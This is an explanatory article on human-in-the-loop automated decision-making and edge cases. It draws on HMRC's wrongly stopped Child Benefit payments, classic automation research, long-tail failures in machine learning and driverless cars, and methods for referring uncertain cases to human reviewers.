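# Human-in-the-Loop Systems and Edge Cases in Automated Decision-Making

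## What human-in-the-loop systems and edge cases are

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated process in which a person decides some cases, or confirms or corrects the machine's decisions, before the result takes effect. Companies and governments use such systems because machines handle ordinary cases quickly and well but make a large share of their errors on unusual ones. An edge case is one that the rules, the training data (the past examples a machine-learning system learns from) or the available information do not adequately cover. Most edge cases are rare, but a rare case that a clear rule covers is easy to decide and is not an edge case.

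### A claim that the data could not settle

In the autumn of 2025, a Belfast mother whom reporters called Maria learned that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had stopped her Child Benefit, a state payment to people responsible for children. With few exceptions, recipients must live in the UK. According to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, Maria had flown from Belfast to Italy for a short break and come home through Dublin. Nobody checks UK passports on the Irish land border, so the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had a record of her leaving but not of her returning. HMRC sent her a 12-page form and asked for three months of bank statements, letters from her child's school and hospital records.

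Travel records could not show whether Maria lived in Belfast, because they look the same for a family that emigrates to Italy and a family that returns through Dublin. She reached a person, but according to her account in The Canary, staff told her that waiving the documents was "not within our remit" and that she had to send them to a stricter department.

A year earlier, an official might have caught the mistake before she heard of it. In a 2024 pilot, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. That check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When the wider rollout began in August 2025, the experienced staff were not yet available, so HMRC used temporary staff. It thought the payroll check, which takes some judgement,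 was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Payments still stopped on the day an enquiry opened, and HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. Within two to four weeks of the first problems, it brought back the payroll check in a simpler form and let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone.

### Where the person stands

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely, for at least four different jobs. In the first, a person decides every case and treats the machine's output as advice. In the second, the machine decides most cases and refers the exceptions to a person. In the third, a person monitors an automatic process and can step in when it goes wrong. In the fourth, a person hears appeals from people already affected by a decision.

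Under the definition used here, the appeals officer is outside the loop, and the monitor is inside it only if there is time to act. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which outcome is being considered. In HMRC's pilot, an experienced official was involved after the data match and before the payment was suspended. The rollout removed that official, although staff still decided whether to end the benefit permanently. The scheme then had a person in the loop for termination but not, in any useful sense, for suspension.

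Appeals did correct some errors. The number of claimants found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as the results of formal reconsiderations came in, according to monthly figures that HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). But an appeal helps only the claimants who make one, and only after they have gone weeks without the money.

### The working parts

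Most of these systems, whatever their field, have the same seven parts, and HMRC's scheme had all of them in some form.

1. Intake gathers the facts. HMRC supplied claimants' names, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and addresses, and the Home Office held passenger details from the airlines.
2. The machine decision turns the facts into a provisional answer. Here that was a match: this claimant seems to have left the country and stayed away.
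3. Detection picks out the cases in which the provisional answer is unreliable. The payroll check did this job in the pilot, though it could not help the self-employed, who do not appear in those records.
4. Allocation settles who decides: the machine or a person, and which person.
5. Handover brings the case to that person along with whatever they need to judge it. For claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area, HMRC relied on a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.
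6. Human review is the judgement itself. Staff read the evidence and either restored the payments or ended them.
7. Feedback changes the system in light of the results. For its second rollout, in March 2026, HMRC put the payroll check back at the start, left out Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, and gave everyone a month to reply before it suspended anything.

Escalation means passing a case from the machine to a person. The machine can flag the case, a member of staff can pull it out, or the customer can phone and insist that a person handle it. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout, so claimants started much of its escalation.

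A fault in one part can easily go unnoticed in the others. Between the pilot and the rollout, the Home Office's search period grew from the last 12 months to the last five years. HMRC had not planned this and, according to the National Audit Office, did not notice until the rollout was under way, because the share of claimants who produced a match had stayed about the same even though the kind of case behind the matches had changed. Weak links between the parts seem to be common. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of safeguards for machine-learning systems in use and found many tools for monitoring or documenting a single stage, but few that connect warning signals to an accountable person and back again.

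### Four things that go by the name of edge case

Engineers and officials call several different problems "edge cases", and each calls for its own remedy.

Rare inputs are cases unlike anything the designers expected or the training data contained, such as a claim for beaver damage to a houseboat. When a machine has too few examples, a person can often reason from similar cases. A crown servant posted overseas is also an unusual Child Benefit claimant, but the rules cover crown servants, so an official who knows about the posting can apply them without difficulty.

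In ambiguous cases, all the facts are available but they support either decision. Such cases came up constantly in HMRC's payroll check. Wages from a UK employer suggest that someone lives in the UK, but less strongly if the employer is international, if the payments have gaps, or if the claimant is a director of the company. Two competent officials could disagree about such a record, and a second opinion would help more than additional data.

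Maria's case was one of missing information, and so was Sharna Vincent's. Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but could not travel because of a serious illness. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reported that HMRC wrote to her about the journey two years later. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. Nobody can work out a missing fact from the file alone, so somebody has to go and get it. These cases are not always rare, since people in Belfast commonly fly home through Dublin.

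In the last kind of edge case, the facts are complete and the machine applies the rule correctly, but the rule gives a bad result. HMRC lengthened its form because it needed more detail from people whose entitlement depended on the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It then sent the long form to every claimant who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality or immigration status. A reviewer who spots such a case needs permission to depart from the rule, which the staff Maria spoke to did not have.

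### Counting the errors

A system can have high overall accuracy and still get many edge cases wrong. Suppose a hypothetical claims office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 9,500 are routine and 500 are edge cases. The machine gets 1% of the routine claims wrong, which is 95 errors, and 30% of the edge cases wrong, which is 150 errors. With 245 errors in total, its overall accuracy is about 97.6%, but 61% of the errors come from the 5% of claims that are edge cases. A claimant with an unusual case is thirty times as likely to get a wrong decision as one with a routine case.

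To send edge cases to people, the office needs a way to flag them, because they arrive without labels. Any flag will be imperfect. Suppose it picks out 800 claims.

| | Edge cases | Routine claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are relevant, here 400 out of 800, or 50%. Recall is the share of relevant cases that are flagged, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. An office that flags every case has 100% recall but only 5% precision, and people must decide every case. Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without a person, which is 92% in the table.

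The 9,200 unflagged claims still contain mistakes. If the machine's error rates hold within each group, it gets 30 of the 100 missed edge cases and 91 of the 9,100 routine claims wrong. That makes 121 silent errors, which are wrong machine decisions that no person saw because they were never flagged. Even with a fairly good flag and flawless reviewers, about half of the original errors get through, and three-quarters of those are in claims that looked routine. In *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) likewise write that many failures in AI products raise no error message and that the wrong answer looks just like a right one.

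HMRC's figures show how much easier it is to measure precision than recall. By late July 2026, Marks reported, the first rollout had closed about 23,700 cases and found 9,300 claimants ineligible, a precision of 39%. In Northern Ireland, precision was 10% (82 out of 826). The problem had already appeared in the pilot, where almost 80% of the flags on Northern Irish families were wrong, according to The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*. Even the 39% may be too high, because HMRC's process ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter, and some of those counted as ineligible may have been eligible.

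HMRC cannot estimate recall from the closed cases because they include nobody the travel data missed. To estimate recall, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claimants.

### From Fitts's list to Bainbridge's ironies

The question of which work to leave to people dates back to at least 1951, when ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up a research plan for American air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), contains a list of what people and machines each do better, which engineers still cite. The group thought people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising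 judgement. They also thought machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculation and other deduction, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The claims office does roughly this. Critics have attacked the idea for decades, and Fitts himself later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). The critics' best point is that people do not have a fixed set of strengths, because automating part of a job changes what the person doing the rest is good at. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a fair approximation of what designers automate, while granting that machines had already overtaken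 people on several items. Their defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens to the people afterwards.

Fitts and colleagues had worried about that too. They considered four possible systems: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with mechanical help. They did not discuss appeals, which could not undo a collision. They distrusted the human monitor most, because people grow bored and inattentive when little happens, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They recommended having machines monitor people instead.

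In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, developed this worry into a full argument about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automating the easy parts of a job can therefore make the hard parts harder.

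Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again when something goes wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. Operators learn a process by running it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Under manual control, some came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a person called in suddenly can't do that. Watching is hard too, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. It is also odd to ask operators to check the work of a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

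*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper whose argument draws on a handful of earlier studies. It does not measure how much skill operators lose, which later researchers have studied. Not all of it applies to office work, because many of the difficulties it describes come from having only minutes or seconds to act. A claims clerk with a week to spare can read the whole file, and Bainbridge thought people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers.

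The argument about practice does carry over. Before automation, a clerk in the invented office saw nineteen routine claims for every edge case and learned from them what a normal claim looks like. After automation, half of the claims clerks see are edge cases, and a new recruit may never learn this. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control on every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. The claims office could do something similar by mixing a random sample of unflagged claims into the clerks' work, which would also let it estimate the flagging system's recall.

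## Why automation handles routine cases and fails on rare ones

Routine cases are easy to automate because past data contains many examples of them, circumstances have not changed since, the record holds the relevant facts, and the rule clearly applies. Company earnings stories fit this description, and the Associated Press has automated its quarterly ones since 2014, according to an article in The Conversation by a researcher in automated journalism. An edge case lacks at least one of these features, and what would help depends on which are missing.

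### Too few examples

Training adjusts a machine-learning system to reduce its average error over past cases. Rare kinds of cases contribute little to that average, so training does little to correct mistakes on them. Mobileye, which sells self-driving technology, makes this point about road scenes, and it also applies to the invented claims office. If one claim in 50,000 concerns beaver damage to a houseboat, getting those claims right would raise overall accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points. Cutting the error rate on routine claims from 1% to 0.99% would raise it by almost five times as much.

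A system can sometimes handle a rare case by analogy with common ones, for example by treating a houseboat as a boat. That doesn't work for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analysed base models, which have learned from a large body of text but have not yet been trained further to be useful and accurate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A finished product can give fewer false answers by declining to answer or looking the date up.

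### A changed environment

A system can also fail when it has plenty of training examples but they come from the wrong conditions. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of a driverless car trained only on sunny days. It may well perform poorly in the rain, and more training on sunny days will not help. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, where such clothing is common.

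HMRC encountered such a change when the Home Office's search period grew from one year to five. Statistical tests can detect some changes by comparing new cases with old ones. But *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that such a test can correctly find no change while a system still fails on rare cases that were there all along. An organisation that monitors only for change will miss these failures.

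### Facts that never entered the record

More training examples would not have settled Maria's case. A model trained on HMRC's closed cases could have learned that about nine in ten matches in Northern Ireland were wrong, but it could not have identified which ones, because no record showed who had come home through Dublin.

Driverless cars have the same problem with a pedestrian who is almost hidden behind a parked van. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists mostly hidden pedestrians among the cases that a system may be unable to learn from one type of sensor. The remedy is another source of information, such as a second type of sensor or, for HMRC, a telephone call.

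### No vehicles in the park

Some cases are uncertain even when all the facts are known. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls it "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world." The rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra of uncertain cases. Bicycles and roller skates, for example, have some features of the clear cases but lack others.

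Hart called this property of rules open texture. He returned to it in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued that no drafter could remove it, "because we are men, not gods." Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee. A town that bans vehicles has chosen peace and quiet over cars, but if nobody thought of electric toy cars, it has not chosen between quiet and the children who want to drive them. When a toy car turns up, someone has to make that choice, and a closer reading of the word "vehicle" will not settle it. Further rules about interpretation help only a little, because they also use general words.

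A programmer who writes rules has to make such choices in advance. The researcher in The Conversation learned this in 2016, when a small team automated nearly 22,000 articles about forecasts for the US presidential election. The software needed a rule for when to call a candidate's lead "large". A four-point lead was normal for Hillary Clinton but would have been big news for Donald Trump, and the team found it very hard to write rules that fitted every past situation, let alone future ones. Hart's criticism that rigid definitions settle future cases "in the dark" applies here.

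Learning from examples does not avoid the problem. Hart described a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is how to behave. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand his father used or whether he put the hat under the seat. The boy can draw on a general knowledge of what adults care about, but a machine-learning system may have only the examples. Koopman suggests that a system trained without examples of yellow raincoats could end up treating anything yellow as a road sign.

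Hart thought some rules were more uncertain than others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances excuse killing, and those can be listed. The duty to take reasonable care in traffic depends on so many circumstances that the law sets only a general standard, which courts apply afterwards. By the same reasoning, stopping at a red light should be much easier to automate than judging how much room to give a wobbling cyclist.

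Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, doubted that the wording of a rule could settle even the core cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but the purpose of the rule hardly requires keeping it out. Fuller's truck is harder for automation than Hart's toy car. A system might detect that the toy car fits the category imperfectly and refer it to a person, but the truck fits perfectly, so a system that checks only the fit has no basis for referring it.

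### How often new kinds of case turn up

People can decide how to handle a new kind of case once it has appeared, but new kinds keep appearing, mainly because ordinary features combine in new ways. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a stop sign, a pole and a person. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed pole, a self-driving car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

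The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with four possible values each give more than a million combinations. At 120,000 claims a year, the hypothetical office would need almost nine years to see each combination once if none repeated. In practice it would take longer, because common combinations repeat constantly and new features keep appearing.

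Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how often new kinds will appear, as part of their work on German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen

Suppose the claims office has sorted 50,000 past claims and found 200 kinds with only one claim each. The chance that the next claim is of an unseen kind is about 200 ÷ 50,000, or 0.4%. The office should expect about 40 claims of unseen kinds among next month's 10,000.

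This works because the next claim should be about as likely to be new as a randomly chosen one of the 50,000 would have been if it had arrived last. That claim would have been new to the office only if no other claim was of its kind, which is true of 200 of the 50,000. Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays rests on the same idea, since the share of birthdays that appear once in the text indicates how many are missing from it.

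*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that not every unseen case is difficult. If the machine got 30% of the 40 new claims wrong, the same rate as for the office's other edge cases, they would account for 12 of its 245 monthly errors. Most of the errors would still come from kinds of claim it had seen before.

The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts its claims. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity, such as walking, which gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each step left more of the data in kinds with few examples, and at the finest sorting about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five. A system may not need five examples of walking at every tilt, however, because categories are useful only if they separate cases that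 need different decisions.

Finally, the estimate assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones and arrive independently. An event like the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many driverless cars encountered dark traffic lights at once, breaks both assumptions.

### The heavy tail

New kinds of case that are each rare can together account for most of the risk. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two hypothetical fleets of driverless cars to show what this means for testing. Each fleet drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The fleets differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

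| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises of all kinds, before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds seen in testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises of all kinds, after fixes | With luck, no more surprises | 1.01 million |

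In the right-hand column, engineers fix about a thousand separate faults and make the cars only 1% better. About 99,000 kinds of surprise remain, and the next billion miles will reveal roughly another thousand. Driving until something fails and then fixing it may therefore never make the cars safe enough. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a car also needs a way to detect that it has met a surprise. Engineers often use confidence scores for this.

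The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show which column real cars belong in, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one slide. Engineers can find out by applying the Good-Turing estimate to their failure logs. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of log entries that are the only one of their kind. That share would be close to zero if there were few kinds of surprise and about 99% if there were many.

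Bauranov (2026) complains in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the same kinds of accident keep happening. Passengers have repeatedly opened doors into oncoming traffic, and cars from the driverless taxi company Waymo illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. Fixes ought to work on failures that repeat, but they do not always. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that when one large model learns the whole task of driving, it is hard to tell which training data will correct a recurring error. A fleet can keep encountering new failures while some old ones resist repair, and the heavy tail of rare cases does not excuse the old ones.

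### Humanity's First Exam

Current AI models can do advanced mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can also answer simple questions, by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One example is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in the same family require the same skill but differ in names, wording or layout.

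The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The drop is smaller than random errors would produce, because the errors cluster on particular questions. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing a test on one version of a case is therefore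 weak evidence that a model will handle the next one.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle, missing the detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. A claims system makes a similar mistake when it treats an unusual claim as the common one it resembles. Most of these questions look ordinary to people, so designers who list edge cases by asking what would surprise a person will miss some of the cases a machine gets wrong.

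None of these scores is the error rate of a deployed system. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in mid-2026. Hart accused some legal scholars of a similar bias, saying they overestimated how uncertain the law was because they studied hard appeal cases. The models also had to answer in one turn without tools, whereas a company can let its system run code, search its records or check its own work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for a car than for an office that handles text. The single-try score is the relevant one for an office that decides each claim once, while the sixteen-answer score matters more for long processes in which every step has to succeed.

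A deployed system could also do worse than these figures, because a company may choose a small model to save money. The weakest one in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 69% on a single try and 19% on the sixteen-answer measure.

### Better models, fallible people and neglected needs

Better models turn some edge cases into routine ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 language models on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. On the second-hardest grade, GPT-5 scored 44% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the hardest, leading models scored only about 22% to 28%, including some lucky guesses. Low scores there were partly built into the test, because Li put questions in that grade only if Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, could not answer them. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of earlier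 research, likewise found that larger models had improved average performance while failures on rare, cultural and time-dependent knowledge persisted.

Each rare disease affects few people, but together they affect about 350 million, according to *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*. Diagnosis often comes late because most doctors know little about these diseases and there are few expert centres. Like machines, doctors fail on rare cases because they have seen too few examples. *AI agents in clinical practice* reports that DeepRare, a system that combines several diagnostic steps, reached 70.6% accuracy across 3,604 patients.

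*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* is good evidence that a system called PhenoBrain roughly matches doctors on the cases tested, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that it beats them. PhenoBrain had the right disease among its first three suggestions in 59% of cases, compared with 51% for physicians who could consult outside sources, and the margins of error overlap. Its lead grows to 69% against 52% when ten suggestions count, but the physicians named fewer than three diseases per case on average, so a longer list could hardly help them.

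On Humanity's First Exam, individual volunteers got 91% of the sampled questions right, scoring below the best models, even though the researchers had chosen questions that models fail and most people pass. But people and models made different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A human reviewer is most useful on tasks that the model does badly and people do well.

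People can notice that something is odd before they know what it is, an advantage these scores do not capture. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He could have driven between them, but the scene felt wrong, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see. This is one careful driver's account, so it is little evidence of how often other drivers would have noticed.

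One objection is that some "edge cases" are common needs that designers chose not to serve. Koopman says companies use the term to play down embarrassing incidents. He defines an edge case as one missing from the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, a company creates edge cases when it chooses where not to collect data. If developers avoid construction zones when collecting data, their car will have trouble with construction workers. School buses are also common, since they run every weekday in term time. HMRC could have written its exemption for trips from Northern Ireland to Ireland before the first rollout instead of the second. When the same kind of case appears in the failure log for the twentieth time, another human review may protect the person affected, but the designers already know enough to change the system.

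## How a system detects a case it should not decide

A trigger is a condition that sends a case from the machine to a person. The common triggers are fixed rules, low confidence, unfamiliar input, disagreement between models, and a request from the person affected. They rely on different evidence, so a case that doesn't set off one may still set off another.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule refers every case that has a stated feature. The invented claims office might refer all claims above £20,000, all claims that involve a death, and all claims from people it has recorded as vulnerable. Such rules select cases by how much a mistake would matter, regardless of how likely it is. The office may want a person to look at a £500,000 claim even if the machine is 99% sure about it. Fixed rules also work from the first day, before the office knows anything about its machine's errors, and an auditor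 can easily check whether staff followed them.

A referral rule can act only on what the record contains, so the rule about vulnerable people will not help a claimant who has never told the office about an illness. The drafter also has to think of the feature in advance, and nobody would have written a rule for beaver damage to a houseboat. Hart's point about vehicles in the park therefore applies to referral rules too. Claimants who learn of an amount limit can stay under it by splitting a claim in two. Rules also flag many easy cases, since a claim for a burnt-down house can be both large and routine.

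### Low confidence

Many machine-learning systems give each possible answer a probability, such as 92% for approving a claim and 8% for refusing it. The usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities, and the system refers the case if the score falls below a threshold. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) calls this ambiguity rejection, because it picks out cases where the evidence supports more than one answer.

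The threshold is of little use unless the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. To check this, the office can take 1,000 past claims that the machine decided at about 90% confidence and count the correct decisions. If only 820 were correct, the machine is overconfident, and the office should treat a score of 90% as 82%. Repeating the check at other confidence levels gives a curve that converts each stated score into a realistic one.

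Besides being well calibrated, the confidence scores have to rank doubtful claims below safe ones. The office's machine gets 97.55% of all claims right. If it reported a confidence of 97.55% for every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help the office choose which claims to refer.

A calibrated score could have helped HMRC even though its records lacked the decisive fact. A model trained on the results of the first rollout would have given a typical match in Northern Ireland a confidence of about 10%. A score that low is a good reason to ask before stopping payments.

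### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out where the threshold should be. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a referral cost *c*. If the machine's top answer has probability *p*, letting the machine decide costs 1 − *p* on average, and referring the case costs *c*. The machine should therefore decide only when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*:

decide if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*; otherwise refer

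If an error is five times as bad as a referral, the machine should decide when its answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter, because 0.88 and 0.96 both lead the machine to decide the case. Poor calibration does harm only when it moves the estimated probability across the threshold. In a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half, so the machine should decide every case if a referral is more than half as bad as an error.

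An organisation that cannot put a price on errors can instead set a maximum error rate for the machine's decisions, or a minimum coverage (the share of cases the machine decides). Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as pricing errors does, which is to refer cases whose expected error is above some cut-off.

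Chow's result assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each answer. The claims office might, for example, require more confidence to refuse a claim than to approve one. The rule also assigns the same penalty to every referral, although reviewers are better at some cases than others. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training a system to send a case to a person who is likely to do better.

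### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can set the cut-off without relying on the machine's probabilities. It outputs a list of answers that remain plausible. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses the length of this list as the trigger for deferring a case. The procedure would run as follows in the claims office, with a target of 99%.

1. Set aside 1,000 past claims that the machine did not train on and for which the office knows the right answer.
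2. Score each claim by how unlikely the machine found the right answer. If it gave the right answer a probability of 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. Find the cut-off that about 99% of the scores do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new claim, keep every answer with a score of 0.93 or less, which means a probability of at least 7%. If only one answer is left, the machine decides. If both are left, a person does.

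The system decides a claim itself when its probabilities for the two outcomes are 95% and 5%, and sends the claim to a person when they are 60% and 40%. It can also use 1,000 past claims with known outcomes to produce a list of possible answers for each new claim. The list will contain the right answer for at least 99% of new claims on average, even if the system is badly calibrated, as long as the new claims come from the same source as the 1,000.

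Bary and colleagues tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The models alone were 92% to 94% accurate and the average human labeller about 95%, while the combination reached 99.57%. This result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers reported the target that gave the highest accuracy and had dozens of labellers to choose from for each picture.

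The main limit for edge cases is that the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. A 99% guarantee allows the right answer to be missing from the list for 100 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims. If all 100 were among the 500 edge cases, the list would omit the right answer for one edge case in five, and the guarantee would still hold. A list of both answers always contains the right one, so the machine would have decided all 100 claims wrongly without human review.

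The office could run the procedure separately for each kind of claim. For a 99% guarantee, it would need at least 99 past claims of a kind before it could rule out any answer. With fewer, both answers stay on the list and the claim goes to a person, which is sensible for a rare kind. But the office would first have to recognise which kind a claim is, and edge cases are not labelled when they come in.

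### Unfamiliar input

A model can be highly confident about a case unlike any in its training data. Its confidence depends on how far the case lies from the boundary between two answers, and an unusual case can lie far from that boundary. A novelty detector therefore measures how closely the case resembles the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those it was trained on.

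Novelty detectors miss the ambiguous cases that a confidence score catches. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues compared the two on medical images. On MRI scans for brain cancer, a confidence threshold rejected 36 ambiguous images and no unfamiliar ones, while a novelty detector rejected 28 unfamiliar images and no ambiguous ones. The researchers' own method, which learns from past mistakes when to reject an image, rejected both kinds, with 18 unfamiliar and 13 ambiguous images. But it caught only 5 outright failures, compared with 7 for the confidence threshold and 6 for the novelty detector.

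Novelty detectors also raise false alarms, because many unfamiliar cases are easy to decide. They are especially likely to miss a case that looks ordinary but differs in one important detail. Fuller's truck, for example, looks like any other truck, and the altered puzzles in Humanity's First Exam look like the familiar versions.

### Disagreement between models

Another method is to train several models separately and refer a case to a person when their outputs differ. The models may give different answers where the training data doesn't determine the right one. This method takes more computation, since every model has to process every case, and it fails when the models all make the same mistake. They may do so with high confidence if, for example, none of them was trained on examples of yellow raincoats.

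A company can get a similar signal from a language model by asking the same question several times and comparing what the answers mean. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of the answers they withheld were wrong when they chose those to which a model had given the lowest probabilities, compared with 85% when they chose those that varied most in meaning. This method misses errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as models often did on Humanity's First Exam.

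### Requests from the person affected

The person affected may know facts that no record contains and that the automatic triggers cannot supply. For example, Maria knew she had come home through Dublin, and Sharna Vincent knew her family had never boarded the plane.

People can ask for a review only if they know about the decision, realise it is wrong and can reach someone. They also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour. The claims office will hear about many of the claims it wrongly refused but few of those it wrongly paid, so complaints are a poor guide to its overall error rate. Requests come too late to prevent harm unless the organisation gives notice before it acts, as HMRC did in its second rollout. Some chat services look for signs of frustration instead of waiting for a request.

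### What the detector leaves behind

Suppose the claims office combines several triggers into a detector that flags 80% of edge cases and 5% of routine claims. The detector sends reviewers 400 edge cases and 475 routine claims, 875 in total. Suppose also that the reviewers get 5% of each kind wrong.

| | Machine alone | Silent errors | Reviewers' errors | Total with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
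| Edge cases | 150 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Routine claims | 95 | 90 | 24 | 114 |
| All claims | 245 | 120 | 44 | 164 |

Total errors fall by a third, from 245 to about 164, and about 120 of those that remain are silent. All of the improvement comes from the edge cases. Errors on routine claims go up, because the reviewers get 5% of them wrong and the machine only 1%. When the detector flags a routine claim by mistake, it wastes a reviewer's time and makes a wrong decision more likely.

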